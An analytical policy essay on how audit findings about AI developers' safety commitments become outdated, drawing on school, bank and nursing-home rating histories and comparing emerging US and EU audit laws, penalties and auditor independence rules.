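The simplest rule is an expiry date. A publisher that wants at least 80% confidence in every old pass could use the model to set one. At a 5% lapse rate, a pass would last one year. At 15% it would last one quarter, and at 1% it would never expire, because confidence never falls below 91%. A single time limit for all commitments will therefore be too long for some and too short for others. An expiry date is still a good backstop, because it works even if nobody notices a change. When a rating expires, the publisher should mark the commitment as unknown rather than failed.

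It is more honest to leave an old result as it was and widen the range around the total than to lower the score automatically, for example by counting a pass as 1 in the first year and 0.8 in the second. Some publishers might prefer the automatic reduction, which gives the developer a reason to ask for a new examination and may be more accurate on average. But it would look to readers as if the developer's conduct had got worse, when nobody had checked. The 0.8 would be made up, much like the scores Leapfrog gave hospitals that skipped its survey. By the same logic, the publisher would also have to raise old failures every year, and few would want to defend that.

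Brundage and colleagues argue that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, an auditor might report that a model's misuse filters worked, and that this finding holds only while the developer keeps the same model, filter settings and permissions. If the developer then gives the model access to the internet, the finding lapses the same day.

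The auditor should tie each finding to the wording of the commitment and the controls tested, so that the finding lapses when either changes. If findings lapsed whenever the developer edited its safety framework, hardly any would survive. Anthropic, for example, revises its policy often, and many of the edits have nothing to do with any given commitment. A condition such as "no material change" would also be a poor choice, because it lets the developer decide what is material. The developer will usually be the first to know about a change, so the audit contract should require it to report specified changes within a few days, and the auditor should check the records for any it left out.

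The auditor could also re-examine a commitment after certain events, such as a new release, a serious incident or the departure of the person responsible. This replaces the old finding with a new one, whereas a condition only cancels it. It also takes much more work. If the developer releases four models a year and each release leads to new examinations of five commitments, the auditor needs to do 20 examinations a year but can do only 10. It would have to re-examine commitments only after the most dangerous changes, or automate some of the examinations.

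CQC's experience suggests that events alone are not enough to keep ratings current. It used to set a maximum time between inspections, and expected to re-inspect an inadequate service within 6 to 12 months. After a consultation in 2021, it dropped the fixed intervals and set priorities using risk indicators, such as complaints and whistleblowing. According to DHSC, the average age of overall ratings rose from 2 years in 2020 to 3 years and 11 months in 2024. The pandemic and a shortage of inspectors probably caused much of the rise. But without a deadline, CQC could keep postponing inspections of services that seemed to be doing well, and outstanding ratings were the oldest, at almost five years on average.

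### Slow and fast commitments

Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things more often the faster they change. They propose periodic deep reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, reviews after major events such as releases and incidents, and continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration. A schedule for a developer with 40 commitments might look as follows. The intervals are suggestions based on the certification and audit rules, not measured rates.

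| Commitment | How fast it can change | Examination | When an old pass ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve or block a release | Usually over years | Full review every third year, short check every year | After three years, or when the people or rules change |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Usually over years, but trust can go quickly | Full review every third year, staff interviews every year | After three years, or after a credible report of retaliation |
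| Tests for dangerous abilities | With each new model | A sample of releases each year | When the developer releases a more capable model |
| Security of model weights | At any time | Every year, as part of the fixed core | At the end of the year |
| Filters and permissions on a deployed model | Within hours | Automated comparison with the version the auditor tested | When the settings no longer match |

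Governance usually changes slowly, but a company can replace its head of safety in a day. The new head may ignore the written procedure for approving releases without changing its text, and an auditor who compared only the documents would miss this. The yearly check should therefore also trace one recent release decision from the first test result to the final signature.

Monitoring a configuration is easier to automate. The auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the filters, instructions and permissions it tested, and software can compare it with the live system every hour. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous. Developers adjust these settings often, so the auditor needs a rule for sorting the alerts. It could agree in advance to allow certain changes, such as stricter filters, and treat the finding as lapsed after any other change until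 someone has tested the new version. The auditor must also control the monitoring software or be able to check it, since a developer could otherwise supply the old fingerprint to keep a good rating.

### Showing readers which ratings are old

A carried-forward rating should show the date when the auditor gathered the evidence, because the publication date can be much later. Some hospital trusts told The NHS Alliance that they had waited more than a year for an inspection report. Under the model's assumptions, a pass that is already a year old when published deserves 81% confidence, not 95%. A combined rating should show the dates of both its oldest and newest parts. With those dates, readers would have known that most of Wythenshawe Hospital's 2023 rating dated from 2018.

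Old results should also stay out of the coverage figure and the main score. Suppose the 20 earlier results in the running example date from 2024. This year the auditor checks them for changes and finds that six of the passes no longer hold, because the developer has rewritten two of the commitments and replaced the controls behind the other four. The publisher could show the results like this.

| Status | Commitments | Met | Not met | Date of evidence |
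|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined this year | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2026 |
| Carried forward, no material change found | 14 | 12 | 2 | 2024 |
| Lapsed after a material change | 6 | Unknown | Unknown | None current |
| Never examined | 10 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

The headline would be "8 of the 10 commitments examined in 2026", with coverage of 25%. A reader who trusts the carried-forward results can count 20 commitments as met and 4 as failed, which puts the overall share met between 50% and 90%. Reusing all 20 old results without checking them gave a narrower range, 65% to 90%, only because it counted six passes that were no longer supported by evidence.

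The two old failures stay in the table even though they are as old as the passes. If a failure lapsed after any change, a developer could remove it by rewording the commitment or switching tools. The developer should instead be able to ask for a prompt re-examination. Richards suggested something similar for hospitals. A minor fault would still appear in the report, but it would not affect the rating if the hospital proved it had fixed the fault within about two weeks.

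Each old result needs a clear label, such as "Met in 2024, not re-examined", and a different symbol from the new results, because a hurried reader can easily miss a date in small print next to an ordinary green tick. The publisher should keep the ratings on a web page that the auditor can update on the day a finding expires, because a developer may go on circulating a PDF long after its results have expired. The page should also keep a dated record of every change, so that a customer who relied on a rating in March can check what the rating was then.

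## How well carried-forward ratings have held up

The model of falling confidence uses invented lapse rates because nobody has measured them for AI developers. But regulators of English schools, American banks and American nursing homes have let ratings grow old and later re-examined the same institutions. Their records show how well the old ratings held up, although something else was also changing in each case.

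### "Outstanding" schools in England

Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, used to grade every school as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. In 2012 the Department for Education exempted outstanding primary and secondary schools from routine inspection. Ofsted could still visit if data or complaints raised concerns, or if the school changed significantly. When the exemption ended in November 2020, 43% of the 3,400 exempt schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection.

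Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) covers the 371 exempt schools that had a graded inspection in 2021/22, on average more than 13 years after their last one. Only 17% were still outstanding, while 62% were good and 21% were worse. Ofsted had used its data to assess the risk at these schools many times and had never found enough cause for concern to send inspectors.

The criteria had changed, so a school could lose its grade without getting worse, and we can't conclude that 83% of the schools had declined. Ofsted had not inspected 82% of the exempt schools under either of its two latest frameworks. For about a fifth, the last graded inspection was a lighter kind that Ofsted used between 2006 and 2009. The 2019 framework also made the top grade harder to get, according to Whittaker in *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*

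But the 2019 framework can't be the whole explanation. In 2018/19, the year before it took effect, only 16% of the outstanding primary and secondary schools that Ofsted inspected kept the grade. Ofsted had picked many of these schools because it was worried about them, which would lower the figure. Whittaker's *Twofold rise in secondaries losing outstanding rating under Ofsted clampdown* reports that 75% of the outstanding secondary schools inspected in 2018/19 lost the grade, up from 38% the year before. The same framework was in force in both years, so the choice of schools, or how strictly inspectors apply the criteria, can matter as much as a new framework.

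The 21% of schools that fell below good are better evidence of real problems, because a higher bar for "outstanding" would turn an outstanding school into a good one but doesn't easily explain a fall of two grades. Among primary schools, 21% of the exempt ones fell below good, compared with 10% of all primary schools at their latest inspection. Among secondary schools, the figures were 21% and 20%.

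Chance probably also contributed. Some schools will have earned the top grade partly because inspectors came on a good day, and those schools would tend to do worse next time even if nothing had changed. For the same reason, some schools with poor grades would tend to do better.

Ofsted first visited the schools that had waited longest, so the order of visits also affects the results. The next table uses figures for August 2024 from Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024), which include a few nursery and special schools that were never exempt.

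| School year | Outstanding schools given a graded inspection | Stayed outstanding | Fell below good | Good schools that rose to outstanding | Good schools that fell below good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 419 | 16% | 22% | 4% | 39% |
| 2022/23 | 579 | 21% | 13% | 6% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 1,214 | 39% | 6% | 9% | 22% |

The share of schools keeping the top grade more than doubled in two years. An earlier edition, Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) for December 2023, also shows a rise among exempt schools alone, from 20% in 2022/23 to 36% in autumn 2023. The later visits were to schools with more recent grades, so a rise would be expected if grades become less reliable with age. But the share of good schools rising to outstanding also roughly doubled, which the order of visits to outstanding schools can't explain.

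Whittaker reports several other explanations. Schools had more time to recover from the pandemic and to learn what the new framework rewarded. Inspectors may also have become more reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a head teacher's death. Ofsted said there was "no clear reason" for the rise.

The figures give only a very rough rate of decline. If schools had fallen below the standard at a steady rate, 17% remaining after 13 years would mean that about 13% of those still meeting it fell below it each year. The true rate could be lower, because the criteria became stricter. It could also be higher, because about 1,900 of the 3,900 schools that were outstanding in 2012 had lost the grade before the exemption ended, and the 2021/22 results leave them out.

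Comparing schools within one year avoids the change in criteria. In 2023/24 Ofsted also made shorter, ungraded visits to outstanding schools. Inspectors thought 38% of the previously exempt schools and 26% of the others might no longer deserve the grade. The gap of 12 percentage points is probably a better guide than the 83% to the effect of going without inspection, although the two groups contain different types of school.

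Even very old grades carried some information. In 2021/22, 16% of schools previously graded outstanding were graded outstanding again, while 4% of schools previously graded good moved up to outstanding. The outstanding schools were also much less likely to fall below good. Part of this difference arose because Ofsted often chose good schools for graded inspections when it already had doubts about them. Still, parents probably did better using the old grades to compare schools than taking "outstanding" literally.

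Ofsted warned readers about the change of framework, but mostly too late for parents, who needed the warning while schools were still advertising their old grades. Schools Week's *Outstanding schools not inspected for 15 years downgraded in first Ofsted reports* describes a note in the new reports explaining that inspectors had awarded the earlier grade under different criteria.

### How long bank ratings stayed useful

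Under the CAMEL system, American bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, and then give it an overall rating. The ratings are confidential, but banks also file public financial data every quarter, so economists can test whether an old rating is better than current data.

Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, tested how well ratings predicted which banks would fail. They built a simple statistical model from seven financial measures, such as capital and overdue loans, using earlier failures to set the weights. They then ranked 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 in two ways, by their latest rating and by the model's estimate from current data. In the two years from April 1988, 244 of the banks failed. The table shows what share of the failures came from the worst-ranked 10% of banks on each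 list.

| Banks included, by age of rating | Number of banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Last four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| Only ratings from 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

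Ratings identified bank failures about as well as the financial data for two quarters, then did worse. Cole and Gunther's *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998) likewise finds that ratings become noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter. Only the last row is made up entirely of old ratings. Those ratings, all at least a year old, still identified 59% of failures, compared with about 10% for picking banks at random.

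Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used about 49,000 full examinations from 1989 to 1995 and tried to predict each bank's next rating. One model used only current financial data, and the other also used the bank's previous rating. They estimated both models on one year's examinations and tested them on the next year's.

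Each model assigned a probability to every possible rating. Hirtle and Lopez gave it a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* was the probability it had assigned to the actual rating. A probability of 50% meant a penalty of 0.69, and 30% meant 1.20. The old rating was useful if including it in the model lowered the average penalty.

Adding an earlier rating improved predictions for 6 to 12 quarters, depending on the year. In the 1990 data, for example, adding a rating up to six quarters old raised the share of correct predictions from about 67% to 75%. When the rating was older, the models with and without it were both right only about 40% of the time. Including a rating more than 12 quarters old usually made predictions worse.

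Cole and Gunther disagree with Hirtle and Lopez less than it appears from their numbers. Cole and Gunther asked whether the old rating was better than current data, while Hirtle and Lopez asked whether it added anything to current data. Suppose current data catches 86 of every 100 failures and old ratings catch 73. The old ratings are still useful if they catch even a few of the 14 failures that the data missed.

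Cole and Gunther also predicted bank failures, which are rare and can come quickly, whereas Hirtle and Lopez predicted later ratings, which change slowly at most banks. A bank's previous rating may also have influenced examiners when they set the new one, which would make old ratings look more useful than they were. Cole and Gunther studied a banking crisis, while much of Hirtle and Lopez's data comes from the recovery. Hirtle and Lopez found that ratings became outdated faster in the bad years.

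Ratings of weak banks, those rated 3, 4 or 5, became useless fastest, after three to six quarters. Hirtle and Lopez stress that regulators should examine banks before ratings reach that point. They considered the legal requirement of a yearly examination reasonable.

Current data worked much better for banks than for schools, where years of risk assessments had missed many of the problems. One likely reason is that a bank's capital and losses largely determine whether it survives, while inspectors judge many aspects of a school that its data doesn't measure. The bank data also depended on examinations, since examiners make banks correct their accounts. Cole and Gunther therefore recommended using monitoring to supplement examinations, not replace them.

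### Frozen ratings for nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a US federal agency, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. In March 2020 it suspended most routine inspections because of the pandemic, then froze the inspection part of the rating as it stood on 3 March. According to JD Supra's *Five Star Quality Rating System Changes*, CMS was concerned that homes inspected after that date would otherwise count too heavily. CMS still published new inspection findings through a separate link, as the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *CMS QSO Memo Release* explains, so readers could see evidence that the stars did not reflect.

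In *Updates to the Nursing Home Compare website and Five Star Quality Rating* (2020), CMS announced that it would resume calculating inspection ratings on 27 January 2021. But it had little new evidence to use. By the end of May 2021, 71% of nursing homes had gone at least 16 months without a standard inspection, according to HHS OIG, the US health department's inspector general. Their last standard inspection was therefore before the pandemic closed the homes to routine visits.

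The new evidence came mostly from short infection-control inspections, which CMS counted in the resumed ratings. HHS OIG's *Onsite Surveys of Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that the spring 2020 inspections identified few faults, partly because they were narrow and inspectors spent less time on site. A home could therefore have a newly calculated rating even though inspectors had not recently checked most of what the rating covered. The Care Quality Commission gave a similar impression of a recent assessment when it put a 2023 date on a hospital rating based mostly on findings from 2018.

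CMS does not appear to have published how many homes gained or lost stars in January 2021. Even a full count would not show whether care had worsened overall, because CMS grades inspections on a curve. The best 10% of homes in each state get five stars for inspections and the worst 20% get one, according to *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores*. If every home in a state declined by the same amount, they would all keep their stars.

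About 36% of nursing homes lost overall stars when CMS updated its rating system in April 2019, after an earlier freeze on inspection ratings, according to an industry analysis in Medicare Agent News' *36% of Skilled Nursing Facilities See Star-Rating Declines After CMS Changes Take Effect* (2019). CMS made other changes to the ratings at the same time, so the figure doesn't show how many of the frozen ratings had become wrong.

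CMS (2019) explained that it imposed the earlier freeze because it was introducing a new inspection process in stages. It kept the ratings unchanged until inspectors had visited every home at least once under the new process. This kept the ratings comparable, but the freeze lasted over a year. Ofsted instead replaced grades one school at a time, and by August 2024 only 49% of schools had a grade under its current framework. An AI auditor that changes its criteria faces the same choice. Since findings about AI developers go out of date quickly, it should probably publish new results as they come in and state which criteria it used for each.

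### AI developers have no comparable record

No outside auditor appears to have examined the same commitments at an AI developer twice and published both results. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's case that its models pose little sabotage risk come closest. But the reviews covered different models, so the second result doesn't show whether the first would still have held.

The subject of a review can change quickly. METR spent ten weeks on the first review, which it finished on 28 October 2025. Fifteen weeks later, it began reviewing the case for a newer model, Opus 4.6. A yearly audit that examined one model in depth could easily be out of date for most of the year. Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which suggests that it doesn't expect its own assessments to stay current for much longer than that.

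The written commitments also change quickly. Anthropic rewrote the May 2025 version of its policy nine months later, then issued four more versions by July 2026. OpenAI added a second framework in May 2026. In summer 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were retreating from their safety pledges.

Counting versions exaggerates the problem, since many revisions leave most commitments unchanged. A better measure would be the share of individual commitments that keep their meaning. If each of four revisions changed a random 5% of a developer's 40 commitments, about 33 would still mean the same thing, compared with about 16 if each revision changed 20%. An auditor could measure this without access to the company for any developer whose old frameworks are public.

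### When the promise changes but the conduct does not

A school's or bank's old rating can become wrong because the institution changed or because the regulator changed its criteria. In an audit of commitments, the company being rated writes much of the standard itself, so it can make an old finding obsolete by rewriting a promise, even if its behavior stays the same.

| What changed | Example | What happens to the old finding | What the publisher should show |
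|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | OpenAI says it has fixed flaws that outsiders found in its monitoring of AI agents | It may no longer be true | Unknown until an auditor checks |
| The promise, which became weaker | Anthropic made its promises to delay depend on what competitors do | It still describes the old promise | The old result, the date of the change and both wordings |
| The promise, which became stricter | A developer promises to test every three months instead of every six | A pass may not meet the new promise | Unknown until an auditor compares the records with the new wording |
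| The model | A developer puts an old misuse filter on a more capable model | The filter may work as before and still be inadequate | Unknown until someone tests it on the new model |

The clearest case of a promise becoming weaker is Anthropic's original commitment to pause development, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Suppose an auditor had confirmed in 2025 that Anthropic had the procedures and authority to carry out such a pause. If the publisher carried that passing rating forward after the rewrite under a heading like "halting development", readers would think Anthropic was still bound by the original promise.

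Changing the pass to a fail would also be wrong, because withdrawing a promise is different from breaking it. The auditor can check whether the company followed its own rules for amending the policy, and whether it made the change before or after the promise became inconvenient. A weaker promise doesn't prove that conduct got worse, since a company may keep doing what it no longer promises.

If a developer changes a commitment, a publisher that reassesses an old finding under the new wording can also erase a real lapse. The evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late would not have breached the six-month interval it later adopted.

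If the developer in the running example deleted the two commitments it had breached, its score would rise from 80% to 100% without any change in conduct. The publisher can prevent this by scoring each period against the commitments in force at the time and listing later changes separately. Readers could then see that the developer met 8 of 10 commitments in 2026 and withdrew the other two in 2027.

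### Which lessons carry over to AI audits

The time limits from banking don't carry over to AI developers. A bank rating can be useful for 6 to 12 quarters, but an AI developer may release several models in that time, so a test of its safeguards may not stay valid as long. Cole and Gunther's two quarters doesn't work as a general limit either, because it marks when current financial data became more accurate than the old rating. Most safety commitments have no such data to replace an old rating, so a year-old finding about whistleblower protection may be the best evidence available, even if it is poor.

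Old ratings seem to be better for comparing institutions than for certifying them. Old grades still helped to distinguish stronger schools from weaker ones, and old bank ratings still pointed towards many of the banks that failed. An auditor can therefore use old findings to decide what to examine next, even when they are too old to count towards a published score. For example, a commitment that the developer breached two years ago is a good candidate for a risk-based pick.

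The results for weak banks suggest re-examining poor performers soon. This would catch further decline early and be fairer to developers that have fixed their problems. With a fixed three-year limit, a developer could keep a failing rating long after it had stopped being informative.

Monitoring between audits should work best where the data measures the commitment directly, as it largely did for banks. Software can compare a model's filters with the ones an auditor tested, but it can't detect whether a safety team feels free to object to a release. On commitments of that second kind, a developer with clean data could resemble the schools that passed every risk assessment for 13 years.

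Auditors could start measuring how fast findings about AI developers go out of date. Suppose they re-examined 36 commitments that had passed a year earlier, three chosen at random from each of the 12 developers with safety frameworks. If 7 had lapsed, the estimated lapse rate would be 19% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35%. This estimate would be imprecise but far better than an invented figure, and it would improve each year.

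Both examinations would need to use the same wording and the same test, to avoid Ofsted's problem with changed criteria. A second auditor should also repeat some examinations within weeks of the first, before much could have changed. If the second auditor overturned 8% of the passes they rechecked, then around 8 of the 19 percentage points would come from auditors judging the same conduct differently, and the other 11 would reflect real change at the developers.

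## Laws and standards for auditing AI safety practices

As of December 2026, no American law in force required an outside audit of an AI developer's safety commitments. Illinois has passed a law that will require one, a bill is before Congress, and six companies have made a voluntary promise. None of these specifies how many commitments an auditor must examine, so auditors and the companies that hire them will decide unless someone else writes a standard first.

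### The rules and their status

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Similar laws in California and New York make developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the law firm Cooley notes that neither requires an audit.

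On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws regulating AI auditors. One creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The other has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire either kind of auditor, but an audit can help reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The same source reports that the governor has since ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early.

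The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public promise.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would create a federal requirement for large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit and for very large ones to also hire a government-licensed verifier. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and no action since the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. In September OpenAI supported the bill's requirement for independent audits but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS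 News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can use the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary. The chapter deals mostly with testing models and managing their risks, and does not provide for an outside audit of compliance.

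| | Illinois law | California laws | White House accord | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Section 10 of the law, including the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Controls, monitoring and detection | The developer's own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Outside tests of models |
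| Sampling | No rule | Left to the auditor's procedures | No rule | No rule | Left to future regulations | No rule for commitments |
| Earlier evidence | No rule | Left to the auditor's procedures | No rule | No rule | Report within seven days if a finding no longer holds | Can excuse new outside tests if a model is similarly safe |
| Conclusion | Whether the developer "substantially complied" | Results and remedies | Not specified | Whether the developer "substantially complied" | Whether risk mitigation is acceptable | Test results, which feed the developer's report |
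| Access | Necessary materials, unredacted | Left to the contract | Not specified | Materials, staff and systems | Materials, staff and systems | Adequate access to the model |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Report goes to the client | Not specified | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summaries where necessary |
| Independence | No financial interest; no pay tied to results | Detailed rules on conflicts | "Independent", undefined | No financial interest; no pay tied to results | Licence requires independence from the industry | Independent evaluators |

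AEF-1 is a standard that sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, published it in 2025. An evaluator could use it to refuse bad terms from a developer. It doesn't cover how many commitments a compliance auditor should examine.

### What the audits would cover

The Illinois audit covers only section 10 of the law. Because section 10 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, the audit covers every promise in that framework. It does not cover other sections, such as those on reporting serious incidents within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the law's obligations in general, but the law's text is narrower. If 6 of the 40 commitments in the running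 example came from voluntary pledges or other sections of the law, the auditor would have to consider only 34.

A developer could also reduce the scope by rewriting its framework. Illinois requires the framework to cover ten subjects, but the developer mostly just has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so it could replace a precise promise with a vague one and still comply with that requirement. It would have to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, so outsiders could still see what it had withdrawn.

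Under the White House accord, the outside auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended but doesn't have to compare them with the company's published promises. An auditor could find that a filter for dangerous requests works well without noticing that the company had promised two.

The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a much broader job, which is to judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough as well as whether the developer follows them. This addresses a basic weakness of compliance audits, which a developer with a dangerous model can pass if its framework is lax. However, the bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. An expert in biological weapons may be able to judge how much a model helps an attacker, but has no special skill in estimating its benefits. Two competent verifiers could therefore agree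 about the danger and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is acceptable.

In the EU, outside evaluators test models, while developers review their own adherence to their frameworks at least once a year and send the results to the AI Office. Developers may excuse their own lapses in such reviews, as Anthropic's first-year review showed, but at least a regulator receives the results.

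A federal law could also change the audits in Illinois. The state will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own if those rules are equivalent or stricter and require independent audits of how a developer assesses catastrophic risks and reports incidents. An Illinois audit covers the developer's whole framework, so federal rules could meet the audit condition and still leave out some commitments that an Illinois auditor would have examined.

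### How much an auditor must examine

The Illinois General Assembly requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but AI safety auditors don't yet have any that are widely accepted. An auditor will therefore have to borrow rules from another field, and the audit will depend heavily on which field they choose.

An auditor who followed the financial rules on retesting controls would need to examine about 15 of the 40 commitments a year. One who strictly followed the certifiers' rules for dissimilar sites would examine all 40 in the first year and 12 in each year between full audits. An auditor could also argue that financial standards leave sample size to professional judgement, then examine 10 or even 5. All three could claim to have followed accepted standards.

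The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", which is also hard to judge from a sample. The law doesn't define the phrase. A developer that met 38 of its 40 commitments might have substantially complied if the other two were missed deadlines, but surely not if one of them left its model weights exposed. An auditor who examined only 10 of the 40 should usually decline to give an opinion on the whole, as a financial auditor would. The law doesn't provide for this outcome, so it is unclear whether a developer that receives a report without an opinion has met its duty to have an audit.

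Readers may be able to spot a limited audit, because the report must describe the auditor's method and the kind of information reviewed. But the law doesn't require the report to list the commitments examined. A statement like "We interviewed staff and reviewed a sample of records" might be enough, although a customer would learn almost nothing from it about which commitments were covered.

The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording and the same gaps. The bill goes further for licensed verifiers, because an official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for their assessments and could include a rule on coverage. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed a similar plan for California to write minimum standards. Auditors there will instead file their own operating procedures when they register. If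 the state published those procedures, customers could compare how different auditors choose their samples.

None of the American texts sets an expiry date for findings. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would give a licensed verifier seven days to tell the government and the developer after determining that one of its earlier conclusions no longer held. This is close to the automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues propose, but it depends on the verifier noticing the change. The verifier would also have to report at least every six months, which limits how long it could overlook a change.

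The accord's deadlines will make coverage hard to judge, even for the companies' own boards. According to Stan's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026), the companies must hire auditors by 31 December but have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their controls. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January to review compliance, but the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. Even a limited audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so most boards will probably have little from the auditors to review then. An auditor hired before the standards are final could at least ask for commitments specific enough to test.

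### Access and publication

An Illinois auditor will have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may let the auditor read the materials only on its premises. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will need much longer to compare 40 commitments with thousands of records.

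The Illinois law's list doesn't include staff, but the FRONTIER Act gives auditors access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records. This difference would matter a lot if Chiodo, the auditor quoted in the first section, is right that access to people is worth more than access to documents. An Illinois auditor could argue that it can't assess internal controls without interviews, but it would be easier if the law explicitly gave auditors access to staff.

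Once an Illinois developer receives the audit report, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. The developer has no veto, which is an improvement on the terms METR accepted at Anthropic. But state officials also get only the redacted version, so they may not be able to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. Officials could also see the unredacted report and challenge redactions in the public version that they considered too broad.

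The accord doesn't require companies to publish anything, and the National Law Review notes that the public may have to rely on what companies say about their own results. A developer that must publish its audits can still mislead readers by quoting the best figure. Illinois prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they comply with their frameworks. A developer that advertised "80% of safety commitments met" after an audit of only 10 of its 40 commitments might break that rule, although it could defend itself by showing that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

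### Whether the penalties are large enough

Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failing to comply with its own framework counts as a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue. If the attorney general learned of breaches only through audits, and auditors secretly selected 10 of 40 commitments, a developer considering its first breach would face a 25% chance of a fine of up to $1 million, or an expected cost of at most $250,000.

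A developer with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in almost $1.4 million a day, so releasing a model a week early could easily be worth more than the fine. Bad publicity and lost customers may well deter it more, which makes it more important for the public summary to name breaches clearly.

The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, or an expected $7.5 million given the 25% chance of detection. Daily fines suit continuing failures, such as leaving model weights poorly protected or keeping an auditor out. They do less to prevent a single early release, because the violation may end before anyone calculates the fine.

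### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In every audit described above, the developer chooses the auditor and normally pays for the audit. Illinois law bars either party from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the results. An auditor can meet both conditions and still be lenient with a client because it wants to be hired again. The law also doesn't address gifts in kind, such as the free computing credits that METR used at OpenAI, or require a developer to explain why it has changed auditors.

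California's more detailed independence rules bar a registered auditor from evaluating its own earlier work, negotiating for a job with the client during the audit, or assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the client in the past 12 months. These rules address personal conflicts of interest but not the auditor's need for repeat business.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat that tested a more radical remedy. Factories there had to submit yearly pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The economists worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system.

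The new system changed several things at once:

- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing convenient numbers and not just measuring badly. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard.

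The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. The plants apparently responded because the regulator could now trust the reports. In the later experiment, the same economists doubled the number of inspections, but compliance improved only slightly. The two studies tested different things, but together they suggest that making audits honest can matter more than making them more frequent.

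The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, since the plants got them all together. AI audits are also likely to give less consistent results than smoke measurements, because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer put "significant effort" into an investigation. Re-checks would therefore be most useful for commitments that leave clear records. For vaguer ones, they would still usefully show how much auditors disagree.

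AI developers also have far fewer qualified auditors to choose from, and an auditor who is good at testing cyber abilities may know little about biology. But random assignment doesn't need a large pool. If four firms were qualified to audit a developer, choosing one at random would stop the developer from picking the most lenient.

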